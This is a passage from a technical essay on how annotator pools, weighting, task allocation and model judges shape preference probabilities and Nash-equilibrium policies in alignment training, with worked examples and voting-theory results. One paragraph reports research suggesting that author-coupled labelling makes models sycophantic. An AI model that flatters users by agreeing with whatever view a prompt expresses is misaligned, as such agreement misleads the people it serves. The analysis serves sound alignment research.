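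Differences within a country can be as important as differences between countries. Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four responses, three of which the researchers had curated to express different values, such as religious tradition, secular reasoning or a balance between them. In every country, average scores clustered around "balanced", but substantial minorities leaned towards each combination of values. A pool with the right number of Italians may therefore still misrepresent the mix of opinion among Italians. The researchers made the responses differ on purpose, so ordinary pairs of responses may divide people less.

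*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found little difference between demographic groups in about 23,000 judgments. Ten people judged each scenario by choosing the better of two actions. Their choices split roughly evenly between actions that supported a given trait and actions that opposed it, but the rate of support was consistent across all the demographic groups recorded. If this holds for a given set of prompts, changing the demographic mix of the pool would barely change P, even though individuals disagree a great deal. This finding is compatible with PRISM's, because PRISM's prompts included abortion, religion and the Israel–Palestine conflict, where group differences are more likely.

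### Two ways to correct the weights

The simpler correction gives each person equal weight. Developers calculate each annotator's own win rate for a and average these over the n annotators:

P_equal(a ≻ b) = (1/n)·Σ p_i.

In training, this means multiplying the loss on each comparison by 1/n_i. In the opening example, each comparison from the sixty annotators gets weight 1/10 and each comparison from the other forty gets 1/30, so the weighted totals are 60 and 40. P(a ≻ b) becomes 0.6 and the equilibrium is to play a. If different pairs have different annotators, one weight per person is no longer enough.

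Equal weights make the pool represent the annotators, who may not resemble the target population. Survey researchers deal with this by poststratification, which means reweighting groups to match known population shares. Let P_g be the preference probability within group g and q_g the group's share of the target population. Then

P(a ≻ b) = Σ q_g·P_g(a ≻ b).

In training, each comparison from group g gets a weight of q_g divided by the group's share of the pool. Suppose P_g is 0.6 in the first group and 0.2 in the second, and each group supplied half the comparisons, so P = 0.4 in the raw pool. If the target population is 70% first group and 30% second, P = 0.7 · 0.6 + 0.3 · 0.2 = 0.48, and the equilibrium is b. If the shares are 80% and 20%, P = 0.52 and the equilibrium is a. P reaches 0.5 when the first group's share is 75%, and without a penalty the equilibrium jumps from b to a at that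 point.

Equal weighting needs an identifier for each annotator, which can be a random code. Poststratification also needs each annotator's group, and the early projects did not record this information with the comparisons. The surveys for OpenAI's summaries, InstructGPT and Anthropic's data were anonymous, so nobody can use them to reweight the comparisons by age or nationality. PRISM links each rating to a participant's profile through a pseudonymous code, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* recommends collecting such information for this purpose.

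The target shares must also be known. A census supplies them for age or gender in one country, but no census counts a chatbot's users by religion or political outlook. Matching can fail even for simple categories. Kirk and colleagues bought samples matched to census data on age, gender and ethnicity, but the samples deviated from recent census figures, and the researchers could correct this only partly.

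Groups with few annotators are the hardest to reweight. If a group is 20% of the target but only 15 of 300 annotators, each of those 15 gets a weight of 4 and everyone else gets about 0.84. The usual formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², then gives about 204 people instead of 300. The large weight also magnifies anything unusual about the 15. Poststratification assumes that they resemble the rest of their group, which is doubtful if, for example, the only older people in the pool are those who do paid work online.

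### Which population should the target be?

The reweighting formula does not specify q_g, and the disagreement about what it should be is partly moral. Ouyang and colleagues listed several groups with a claim to influence: the organisation that trains the model, its customers, the people who use those customers' products, and the wider public the model may affect. They did not claim that their own sources of preferences were the right ones. For most of the project, OpenAI selected its users from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, so even a perfect sample of users would have represented an unusual group.

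The choice between users and citizens as the target population can change the result even when the data stay the same. In the example with P_g = 0.6 and 0.2, suppose the first group makes up 80% of users and 70% of citizens. A model trained for users plays a, and a model trained for citizens plays b. The case for users is that they live with the answers every day and know what they need. But a target made up of current users excludes people whom the present model serves badly, since many of them will have stopped using it. Counting all citizens equally avoids this, but it gives people a say on specialist answers they will never read.

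A third proposal gives more weight to the people a response affects. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when text disproportionately affects a minority group, annotators from that group might be weighted more heavily. In the 80–20 example, doubling the second group's share to 40% lowers P from 0.52 to 0.44 and reverses the outcome. The target shares would then vary by prompt, and someone would have to decide which groups each prompt affects. Kirk and colleagues add that some preferences may not deserve to count in full, for example when people like a human-sounding chatbot despite evidence that it harms them. Weighting people differently cannot settle which of their preferences should count.

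Papers on Nash learning mostly don't discuss this choice. Halpern and colleagues, however, treat generalising from sampled annotators to the broader population of users as a separate problem, alongside generalising to new prompts and new responses. A preference model can predict its own annotators' preferences perfectly and still mispredict those of the broader population.

### When a few people give many answers

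Correct weights remove a bias, but the pool can still be wrong by chance. Comparisons from the same person are not independent, because a taste for short answers follows a person from one prompt to the next. Suppose k people each give m answers, and two answers from the same person have correlation ρ. The variance of the pooled win rate is

P(1 − P)/(km) · (1 + (m − 1)·ρ).

The last factor, called the design effect, is how much the variance grows because the same people answer repeatedly. With 20 people, 20 answers each and ρ = 0.3, it is 1 + 19 · 0.3 = 6.7, so the 400 comparisons carry as much information as about 400/6.7 ≈ 60 independent ones. If a wins 55% of them, the correct 95% interval runs from about 42% to 68%, which includes 50%. A calculation that ignores the clustering gives an interval from just over 50% to 60%, which appears to show a majority for a.

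The error matters because the equilibrium puts all its probability on the response that wins the majority. If 52% of the population prefers a, a pool of 400 independent comparisons shows a majority for b about 21% of the time. With the 20 annotators above, this happens about 38% of the time. More answers from the same people hardly help, since with ρ = 0.3 even unlimited answers from 20 people are equivalent to at most 20/0.3 ≈ 67 independent ones.

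Unequal workloads further reduce the number of independent comparisons a pool is worth. In a very large pool, that number approaches 1/(ρ·Σν_i²), where ρ is the correlation between answers from the same annotator and ν_i is annotator i's share of the comparisons. If 20 people supply 80% of the data, Σν_i² is at least 20 · 0.04² = 0.032. Anthropic's dataset has more than 160,000 comparisons. If its early workload, which was this concentrated, had stayed so throughout and ρ were 0.3, the dataset would measure a general taste, such as one for short answers, no more precisely than about 104 independent people who each answered once. The true value of ρ depends on the subject and is probably much lower for questions with a correct answer, such as which of two calculations contains a mistake.

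When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons from each ranking task into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, which they attributed to the strong correlation between comparisons from the same task. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons, but the eight between neighbours determine all the others. In the PRISM experiment on choosing a model, groups of decision-makers became more likely to pick one that the population liked less as their size fell from 100 people to 10. Reweighting can't fix this because it doesn't add people.

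### Model judges

Some pools contain no human choices, because a language model compares the responses. Published Nash-training experiments use such judges at different stages. Munos and colleagues started with a language model instructed to act as "an expert summary rater", then trained it on human comparisons of summaries. Their equilibrium therefore mainly represents OpenAI's contractors, who made those comparisons, though the original model's judgments may still influence it where the human data is sparse.

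One evaluation used PaLM 2 as the judge, drawing 2,000 samples for each match-up between policies and counting how often it preferred the first policy's summary. A 60% win rate in this test reflects differences between texts and randomness in the judge's output, so it does not mean that 40% of people would prefer the second policy's summaries.

In their experiments, Maura-Rivero and colleagues avoided the question of who is in the pool by specifying a population themselves and generating comparisons from it. The practical version of Direct Nash Optimization relies on a language model's ratings, so its "population" is that one model and its instructions.

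With a single judge, ν puts all its weight on one annotator. If the judge always gives the same verdict on a pair, P is 0 or 1 and every preference looks unanimous. If its verdicts are random, P can take values in between, but these measure how often the judge's own verdict varies. Either way, more labels reduce uncertainty about the judge's preferences but provide no new information about people's.

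Mixed pools behave like an electorate with one very busy voter. Let λ be the share of comparisons that come from people. Then

P(a ≻ b) = λ·P_human(a ≻ b) + (1 − λ)·P_judge(a ≻ b).

Suppose 60% of people prefer a and the model judge always prefers b. If humans supply 80% of the comparisons, the pooled probability that a is preferred to b is P = 0.8 · 0.6 = 0.48, so the equilibrium plays b. The judge overturns the human majority whenever it supplies more than a sixth of the labels. Model labels cost much less than human ones, so developers can easily pass that point without intending to let the judge decide the outcome.

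A judge can also estimate what people would choose, if developers fit it to human comparisons and use its predicted probabilities. An output of 0.6 then means that about 60% of the annotators behind its training data would prefer a. Kirk and colleagues suggest using PRISM to calibrate model judges against a more diverse set of raters. A judge fitted to human comparisons carries the ν of that data, including any excess weight on a few busy workers, into every new comparison it labels. Developers who want a different population have to correct the weights before they fit the judge, because its labels don't show which annotators they came from.

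## Who is shown which pair: the effect of task allocation

A pool can include the right people in the right proportions and still misrepresent them, because different people may judge different pairs of responses. *Task allocation* is the rule that decides which annotator sees which prompt and pair. A project may send programming questions to programmers, let annotators choose their own work, or take answers from whoever visits a website. Each arrangement changes whose preferences the preference probability for a given pair describes.

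### The independence assumption

Munos and colleagues' ideal preference model draws a prompt x from one distribution, responses y and y' from two policies, and an annotator Z from ν. Every task uses the same ν, so Z is independent of the prompt and the responses. The ideal preference probability therefore describes the same annotators for every pair, however the developers sampled the prompts and responses. This independence assumption fails if the choice of responses influences who judges them.

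In that case, the same training procedure estimates something else. Write ν(i | x, y, y') for annotator i's share of the comparisons between y and y' on prompt x, and p_i(y ≻ y' | x) for the probability that this annotator picks y. The model then learns

P(y ≻ y' | x) = Σ ν(i | x, y, y') · p_i(y ≻ y' | x).

The weights can change from one pair to the next, so each entry of the margin matrix can represent a different electorate. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) treats this conditional probability as the basic object that comparison data contain, and defines it only for pairs that somebody compared.

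In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) state the independence assumption in terms of causal inference. Showing a pair to an annotator is like giving a treatment to a patient, and the annotator's choice is the outcome. If patients choose their own treatment, a difference in outcomes may come from the patients rather than the treatment. Researchers call the absence of this problem *unconfoundedness*. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that here it concerns "who scores the texts and not their contents".

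### A cycle that no annotator holds

Suppose group 1 is 60% of the annotators and ranks three responses a, b, c, best first. Group 2 is the other 40% and ranks them b, c, a. The table compares a pool where everyone judges every pair with one where only group 1 judges a against b and only group 2 judges c against a.

| Probability | Everyone judges every pair | Skewed allocation | Who judges under the skewed allocation |
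| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(a ≻ b) | 0.6 | 1 | Group 1 |
| P(b ≻ c) | 1 | 1 | Both groups |
| P(c ≻ a) | 0.4 | 1 | Group 2 |

When everyone judges every pair, a wins 60% of comparisons against each rival and is the Condorcet winner, so the equilibrium always plays a. Under the skewed allocation, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, all unanimously. The three margins are equal, so the equilibrium plays each response one third of the time. If the reference policy gives the three responses equal probability, adding a penalty for leaving it does not change this equilibrium, whatever the value of τ.

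The equilibrium now puts a third of its probability on c, although every annotator prefers b to c. This could not happen if the same annotators judged every pair. Anyone who prefers c to a would also prefer b to a, so b would do at least as well as c against a, and b beats c directly. A policy could therefore always improve by moving probability from c to b. Under the skewed allocation, c beats a but b loses to a, because different people judged the two pairs.

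No one can tell from the equilibrium alone that anything has gone wrong, because a population split evenly among the rankings a > b > c, b > c > a, and c > a > b would have the same one. A third of that population would rank c first, although none of the actual annotators do.

### The triangle inequality test

The probabilities, unlike the equilibrium, do reveal the problem. Nobody with a strict ranking can agree with all three statements in a cycle, so, as noted earlier, every population satisfies

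P(a ≻ b) + P(b ≻ c) + P(c ≻ a) ≤ 2.

The sum is exactly 2 for the properly pooled data and 3 for the skewed data, so no population of strict rankings could have produced the skewed matrix. The same argument, applied to the reversed statements, shows that the sum must also be at least 1. Psychologists often write the upper bound in the equivalent form P(a ≻ b) + P(b ≻ c) − P(a ≻ c) ≤ 1, which resembles the triangle inequality.

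We can see why these limits are enough for three responses by treating the three probabilities as the coordinates of a point in a cube. Each of the six rankings is a corner, with a 1 for every statement it agrees with and a 0 for the others. The remaining two corners, (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), are the two cycles. A population is a weighted average of rankings, so its point lies in the solid whose vertices are the six ranking corners. The inequalities cut off exactly the two cyclic corners, leaving this solid, and the skewed data lie at one of those cyclic corners.

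With n responses, the cube has n(n − 1)/2 dimensions, and the solid whose corners are the rankings is called the *linear ordering polytope*. A set of preference probabilities comes from some population exactly when its point lies in this polytope, as Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues (2017) explain in *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows*. Every set of three responses gives two triangle inequalities, so five responses give 20. Dridi proved in 1980 that satisfying these inequalities, with each probability between 0 and 1, guarantees that the point lies in the polytope for up to five responses, but not for more. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) reviews this result and the many other inequalities needed for larger sets.

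One of these, the 3-fence inequality, already matters with six responses, u₁, u₂, u₃, v₁, v₂ and v₃. Suppose everyone prefers each v to the two u's with different numbers, and every other pair splits 50–50. All the triangle inequalities hold, but no population fits these probabilities. Someone who prefers u₁ to v₁ must rank v₂ above u₁, u₁ above v₁, and v₁ above u₂, so they prefer v₂ to u₂. The same argument works for any two numbers, so nobody can prefer more than one u to the v with the same number. The shares who do so for numbers 1, 2 and 3 can therefore add up to at most 1, but here they add up to 1.5.

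For eight responses, the polytope has at least 488,602,996 faces, each with its own inequality, and Davis-Stober and colleagues knew of no complete list of these inequalities for more than seven responses. They avoid needing one by representing each ranking as a path through a network that adds one response at a time. A population is then a flow along these paths, and a computer can check whether some flow matches the probabilities. For eight responses, the network has only 1,024 links.

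### What a pass or a failure means

Failing the test does not always mean that the allocation was skewed, because the sum can exceed 2 by chance in a small sample. In the properly pooled example, the true sum is exactly 2, so estimates from separate random samples would exceed it about half the time. With 100 independent answers per pair, the standard error of the sum is about 0.07, so a sum of 2.1 would be only weak evidence of skew.

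Random errors by annotators do not by themselves cause failures. Halpern and colleagues note that the Bradley–Terry formula corresponds to adding a particular kind of random noise to each response's reward. This amounts to drawing a new ranking for each comparison, so the resulting probabilities and their averages over people still lie inside the polytope. The same is true when annotators toss a coin between responses they are indifferent to.

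Annotators whose own choices go in circles can fail the test, which psychologists originally developed to look for such circularity in individuals. For example, *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* used the inequalities to examine each person's repeated choices among five items. Circular preferences are a serious possibility with model judges. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) tested 20 language models on choices between gambles and found substantial violations of transitivity in many of them. If one model labelled every pair and the data fail the test, allocation cannot be the cause.

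Passing the inequalities proves even less, because comparisons from several electorates can combine into a matrix that looks as if it came from a single electorate. If the skewed allocation is reversed, so that only group 2 judges a against b and only group 1 judges c against a, then b beats a, a beats c and b beats c, all unanimously. The data satisfy every inequality and appear to come from a population that unanimously ranks b first, a second and c third, but no annotator holds that ranking. The equilibrium always plays b, although 60% of annotators prefer a.

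Some ways of asking the question produce this kind of mixture even when nobody deliberately allocates pairs. In the five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues, people chose one favourite out of four responses. Suppose a developer converts each choice into records of the favourite beating each of the others. Each pair is then judged only by people whose favourite was one of the two. In profile B from the discussion of pooling, response a has 60% support against each rival, but only 20% of people name it as their favourite, against 40% for b and 40% for c. The converted records therefore give P(a ≻ b) = 20/60 = 1/3, and the same for a against c, so the equilibrium puts no probability on a. The converted data score 1/3 + 1/2 + 2/3 = 1.5 and pass the test.

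Many datasets contain only one pair of responses for each prompt, so there is no triangle to check. A developer can still run the test on the fitted preference model by generating several responses to a prompt and adding up the predicted probabilities. Training does not include this check, because the game has an equilibrium even if no population fits the matrix. Kim and colleagues' method for inferring possible group sizes, by contrast, would find none for the skewed data.

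### How projects allocate tasks in practice

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference is a well-documented case of routing by expertise and language. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected 40,476 samples from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions, and divided them into four parts:

| Part | Samples | Company that managed the annotators | Extra requirement |
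| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | 18,638 | Scale AI | None |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | Scale AI | A relevant degree |
| Code | 8,857 | Scale AI | Work experience in software engineering |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Translated | Fluency in the language |

In these parts, annotators at Scale AI mostly called one response clearly better than the other, whereas the answers of those at Translated clustered around "about equal". Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. The data cannot separate these explanations, because no sample went to both companies.

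Their filtering also changed whose preferences were represented, based on the answers people gave. Each sample had three to five annotators, and the researchers kept the three answers that agreed most with each other. If three of five people prefer one response and two strongly prefer the other, the filter removes the two dissenting answers, and the record looks unanimous.

On public comparison sites such as Chatbot Arena, volunteers decide whether to take part and what to ask. Chatbot Arena picks two language models, shows the visitor their answers without naming them, and invites a vote. Visitors are unpaid and need no account, according to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), so nobody can say with confidence which votes came from the same person. The platform changes how often it shows each model as it adds and retires models, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber,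 We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the voters as a "large and changing public". One month's visitors may compare models A and B, while a later month's visitors compare B and C. If tastes shift between those months, the win rates can fail the triangle test even if every visitor is consistent.

The French government runs a similar site to collect comparisons in French. *compar:IA* (2026) reports that its users are disproportionately people already interested in AI or digital tools, partly because the organisers reached out through schools and institutions. Users may also write short prompts to test the models instead of asking for help they need. The prompts and the people who judge the responses differ from those in everyday use.

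Skipping has a similar effect to routing, and a modest amount is enough to create a cycle. Suppose a project offers every pair to everyone in the 60–40 example, but group 1 finds comparisons between c and a tedious and completes only a third of them. For every 100 people offered this pair, 20 from group 1 and 40 from group 2 answer, so P(c ≻ a) = 40/60 ≈ 0.67 instead of 0.4. The other two probabilities stay at 0.6 and 1, so the three sum to about 2.27. The margins are 0.2 for a over b, 1 for b over c and 0.33 for c over a, and the equilibrium plays a, b and c with probabilities of about 0.65, 0.22 and 0.13. The cycle appears as soon as group 1 skips more than a third of the comparisons between c and a, and the equilibrium probability of c then jumps from zero to almost 17%.

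### Each prompt can have its own electorate

Routing whole prompts is less disruptive than routing pairs. The unpenalised game splits into one game per prompt, so if the same mix of people judges every pair on a given prompt, that prompt's matrix describes a real population. The "randomly chosen human" can therefore come from a different population on each prompt. Training a model on HelpSteer3-Preference with an equilibrium method would target the preferences of software engineers on coding questions and those of fluent Korean speakers on Korean ones.

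A policy's win rate across all prompts then has no simple interpretation. If a policy wins 60% of the code comparisons judged by engineers and 60% of the recipe comparisons judged by general annotators, its average is 60%, but this does not mean that 60% of any group would prefer the policy overall, because each group judged only one kind of prompt.

The electorate is narrowest when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more questions about niche topics, receive more technical answers and are more likely to like them. If developers treat these choices as the preferences of users in general, the model may also give technical answers to patients who ask about the same topics.

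Prompts that reveal an opinion raise a further problem. Suppose half of a population supports a policy and half opposes it, and everyone prefers answers that agree with them. Supporters write 90% of the prompts that sound supportive, and opponents write 90% of those that sound hostile. If the writers judge the answers to their own prompts, the answer that agrees with the prompt wins 90% of the time on both kinds, and the equilibrium policy always gives that answer. If annotators from the same evenly split pool were assigned at random, that answer would win only 50% of the time on both.

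*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes the same point about reward models. The bias does not favour one side of a debate, so a dataset that covers both sides can still teach a model to agree. The paper calls the arrangement *author-coupled* labelling and conjectures that it produces more sycophantic models than independent labelling does. One argument for author-coupled labelling is that the person who asked knows what they wanted. If they asked for help with a birthday speech, a stranger's opinion seems a poor substitute for their own.

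### Pairs with a single label

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that often at most one user scores each pair. The observed win rate is then 0 or 1, so a probability such as 0.6 can only be the preference model's prediction, based on other people's answers to similar pairs.

One label per pair is fine if a project assigns annotators at random, because each label is then a random draw from the same population, and the average over many similar pairs approaches that population's preference. If the project assigns annotators by content, the model's prediction can blend the preferences of different groups. Suppose doctors judged all the medical prompts and chose the detailed response 80% of the time, while other people judged all the cooking prompts and chose it 40% of the time. For a question about diet, which resembles both, the model might predict 60%. That number need not match the preference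 of doctors, of the other people, or of the two groups combined, because nobody in either group was asked about diet.

A network can learn about allocation only from what is visible in the text. If annotators differ by language or topic, it can learn different preferences for each. If they differ by time of day, the network averages over them, which may hide a cycle that would appear in the raw counts.

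Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how well reward models predict a group's preferences on prompts that the group never judged. They used Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, in which annotators judged one set of prompts for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and added synthetic labels for the missing combinations. They gave each model the annotator's objective as an input. When objective and type of prompt always matched in training, all three designs scored just under 55% on the missing combinations, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy rose as they added more mismatched examples to the training data. A design that discouraged the network from encoding the type of prompt helped considerably, but only when the training data included some mismatched examples.

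The problem also arises when features of the responses are correlated. In another experiment, they trained reward models on synthetic preferences that depended on how truthful a response was and how well it followed instructions. On test examples where the two features favored different responses, accuracy was 64.5% if the features had been uncorrelated in training and 57.8% if their correlation had been 0.9. The correlation is 0.63 in UltraFeedback, the full dataset they drew on. These experiments used Bradley–Terry rewards, but a preference model also has to extrapolate to combinations missing from its data.

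### Restoring a common population

Random assignment is the most direct remedy. For each prompt and pair, the project draws an annotator from the same list with the same probabilities, which makes Munos and colleagues' assumption true by design. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) models each query as going to an annotator chosen uniformly at random. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call random allocation across a representative population the gold standard. Zhang and colleagues' survey came close by choosing each participant's prompts at random. About 5,000 people saw each prompt, and their mix of tastes differed only by chance from that of the people who saw any other prompt.

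Random assignment fails if people can decline tasks, as the skipping example shows. A project can reduce skipping by paying for time instead of completed tasks, and should record every task it offers as well as every answer.

In an *overlapping panel*, several people answer the same questions. If each panel member judges every pair on a prompt and has a consistent ranking, the results always pass the triangle test, with no allowance for chance, because each person adds at most 2 to the sum. The number of comparisons grows quickly, and five responses already require ten per person. In Community Alignment, the dataset by Zhang and colleagues, at least ten annotators judged the same responses to each of 2,582 prompts. Ten people are too few to settle a close question. If the population is split 60–40, a random ten will have a majority for the less popular response about 17% of the time. Across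 thousands of prompts, however, a developer can use the overlap to check whether groups that judged the same pairs agree. HelpSteer3-Preference also has several annotators per sample, but each sample has only one pair, so the overlap does not connect one pair with another.

When neither design is possible, developers can weight each comparison by the inverse of the probability that its annotator would judge that pair. In the skipping example, members of group 1 complete a third of their comparisons between c and a, so each of those answers gets a weight of 3. The 20 answers from group 1 then count as 60 and the 40 from group 2 still count as 40, which restores P(c ≻ a) = 0.4. The weights must vary by pair because group 1 answers the other pairs at the full rate.

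Weighting works only if every group has some chance of judging every pair, a condition called *overlap*. In the original two-group example, group 2 never judges a against b, so it has no answers to weight, and the developer has to collect more data. The people who answer must also resemble the rest of their group, as with poststratification.

### The case for sending questions to experts

Under random assignment, people who cannot program would have to judge programs. Wang and colleagues argue that difficult and multilingual tasks need specialists, and point out that leading AI companies still hire them despite having the strongest models. Reward models trained on Wang and colleagues' data scored 82.4% on the benchmark RM-Bench, about ten percentage points above earlier results. The comparison does not isolate the effect of using specialists, because the new dataset was also larger and more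 varied than its predecessor.

Evidence from Chatbot Arena suggests that ordinary users judge responses fairly well but miss some mistakes. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the site's developers asked graduate students to check 160 comparisons using search engines. Users agreed with these experts 72% to 83% of the time. The experts agreed with each other 5 to 10 percentage points more often, and the developers attribute most of this gap to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

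How much harm non-experts do depends on whether they guess at random or consistently favour the wrong response. Suppose 10% of annotators are experts who pick the correct response 95% of the time, and the rest guess. The correct response wins 0.1 · 0.95 + 0.9 · 0.5 = 54.5% of comparisons, so the unpenalised equilibrium still always plays it. With τ = 0.1 and an even reference policy, the penalised equilibrium plays it 61% of the time, compared with 99% if only experts judge. If the non-experts instead find a confident wrong answer more convincing and choose it 60% of the time, the correct response wins only 45.5% of comparisons, and the unpenalised equilibrium always plays the wrong one.

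The case for assigning comparisons to experts is weaker when the disagreement is about values or style. A doctor can tell whether a dose is safe, but has no special authority on whether patients want a blunt answer or a gentle one. A medical response raises both kinds of question, and a single comparison doesn't show which one decided the choice. A project could ask experts to remove responses with errors and then let a random sample of the target population choose among the rest, but this would take two rounds of work.

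If a project assigns comparisons by expertise, it should send all the pairs for a prompt to the same pool of annotators. The equilibrium for that prompt then represents an actual group of people, and the developers can say which one.

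## How the equilibrium divides probability between groups

If the pool contains the right people with the right weights, and the same people judge every pair, the preference probabilities describe a real population. Even then, each group's share of the policy's probability may differ greatly from its share of the population.

When there are only two responses, a and b, the unpenalised equilibrium always plays the one that the majority of the pool prefers. When support for a falls below 50%, its probability drops from one to zero. The policy is the same whether 51% or 99% of the pool prefers a, so a minority of 49% gets no more probability than a minority of 1%. Random dictatorship, which plays the favourite of a randomly chosen annotator, would play a 51% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second.

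A Condorcet winner also takes all the probability, even if few people rank it first. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) describes the August 2022 special election for Alaska's seat in Congress. Nick Begich had the fewest first preferences of the three candidates, but a majority preferred him to each of the others. A maximal lottery would always choose Begich, so more than two thirds of voters would never get their favourite.

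Pools of comparisons between language models can give equally one-sided results. When *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* computed the lottery for votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), Gemini 2.5 Pro received all the probability. Yet when voters were grouped by the language they wrote in, two groups drawn at random favoured different models 42% to 47% of the time on the five most disputed pairs of models.

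### Who gains when a group shrinks

Munos and colleagues offer their three-type example as evidence that the equilibrium suits a diverse population. In it, the margin for each pair of responses equals the share of the one type with an opinion about that pair. They give type 1 a share of 1/3 − ε and the other two types 1/3 + ε/2 each. At ε = 0.1, the rule for three-way cycles (each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two) gives these results:

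| Type | Share of population | Opinion | Probability of the response it prefers | Probability of the response it rejects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.233 | y₂ over y₁ | 0.383 | 0.383 |
| 2 | 0.383 | y₁ over y₃ | 0.383 | 0.233 |
| 3 | 0.383 | y₃ over y₂ | 0.233 | 0.383 |

As in the first section, y₂'s probability rises, here from 0.333 to 0.383, when type 1, which prefers y₂, shrinks. Types 2 and 3 are the same size, but the policy plays type 2's preferred response more often than the one type 2 rejects, and does the opposite for type 3.

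As type 1 shrinks, y₁ becomes less risky to play. Response y₃ loses only to y₁, so the equilibrium plays y₃ less. In this example, the probability of each response equals the population share of the type whose opinion does not involve it. If type 1 grew to two thirds of the population, y₃ would get two thirds of the probability and y₂ one sixth. Type 1 might not object, since it is indifferent between y₃ and the alternatives. The three responses are equally likely at ε = 0 only because the three margins are then equal.

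Strict rankings produce similar mismatches. In the cyclic population from the first section, 40% rank a, b, c; 35% rank b, c, a; and 25% rank c, a, b. The equilibrium plays a, b and c with probabilities 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30, so the favourite of the second-largest group gets the least. For any population made up of these three rankings, with each group below one half,

p(a) = 1 − 2 · (share who rank a second),

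and the same formula holds for b and c. Now let 5% of the population switch from b, c, a to a, b, c, which moves a from last place to first on their lists. The share who rank a second is still 25%, so a stays at 0.50. The probability of b falls to 0.10, and that of c rises to 0.40, although the people who switched have moved c from second place to last.

In real elections too, a candidate's number of first preferences is a poor guide to their probability in the maximal lottery. Todd and Volić report that in a 2022 school board race in Oakland, California, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes head to head, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. The maximal lottery for these margins gives Hutchinson 62%, Manigo 33% and Resnick 5%, although Resnick had the most first preferences of the three and Manigo the fewest. By contrast, in a 2021 council race in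 Minneapolis, where three of the five candidates formed a cycle, the lottery gives about 72% to Robin Wonsley Worlobah, who had the most first preferences.

### Smooth inside a cycle, with a jump at a tie

Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium is less sensitive to the makeup of the population than reward maximisation. In their example, reward maximisation switches from always playing y₁ to always playing y₂ as ε changes from positive to negative, while the equilibrium probabilities barely move. This is correct, and it holds for any three-way cycle as long as all three majorities keep their direction. The equilibrium probabilities are then ratios of margins, which change gradually with the groups' shares of the population.

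The example never reaches a tie because each margin equals the share of one type, which is positive as long as that type exists. Most populations, though, are close to one that has a tie. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* gives an example in which English and Spanish speakers compare three models. Both groups prefer model 1 to model 2, and model 2 to model 3, by a margin of 0.6. English speakers also prefer model 1 to model 3 by that margin, but Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to model 1.

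If 49% of the pool is English-speaking, the majorities form a cycle, and the lottery gives 49.5% to model 1, 1% to model 2 and 49.5% to model 3. If 51% is English-speaking, model 1 is the Condorcet winner and gets 100%. A change of two percentage points in the pool therefore takes model 3 from 49.5% to zero. The equilibrium avoids the switch that Munos and colleagues describe, but it has others wherever a majority reverses and creates or removes a Condorcet winner.

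### When the equilibrium mixes

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) show in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair of responses is tied, the equilibrium is mixed if and only if there is no Condorcet winner. A mixed equilibrium then includes at least three responses, because with only two, one would beat the other and an opponent could profit by playing the one that wins.

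A cycle is therefore necessary for mixing but not sufficient. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, 51% prefer y₁ to y₂, 51% prefer y₂ to y₃ and 54% prefer y₃ to y₁. A fourth response, y₄, is preferred to these three by 53%, 52% and 51%. The equilibrium puts all its probability on y₄, despite the cycle among the other responses.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) built training data with this structure, in which one response beats three others that form a cycle. Preference models trained on these data first learned which response was the winner, which raised their accuracy from 50% to 75%. They then learned the cycle, which raised their accuracy towards 100% but would not change the unpenalised equilibrium.

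Even a response in the top cycle can get zero probability. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which two thirds of people prefer the winner of each pair. Response y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₄, y₃ beats y₁ and y₄, and y₄ beats y₁. The equilibrium divides its probability equally between y₁, y₂ and y₃. Two thirds of people prefer y₄ to y₁, but the policy plays y₁ a third of the time and never plays y₄.

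Whether a minority's response gets any probability can also depend on which other responses are available. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) starts with three voters, two of whom prefer a₁ to a₂, so the lottery never picks a₂. It then adds a third option that beats a₁ and loses to a₂, both by two votes to one. Each option now gets a probability of one third, even though the voters and their preferences between a₁ and a₂ are unchanged.

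### How often majorities cycle

The answer depends heavily on how one imagines the population. When Liu and colleagues drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, about 6% of the resulting populations had a majority cycle. With more responses, cycles become much more common. For n responses and a fixed number m of annotators, each with a random ranking, they prove that the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as n grows. The probability of a Condorcet winner shrinks roughly in proportion to

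n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

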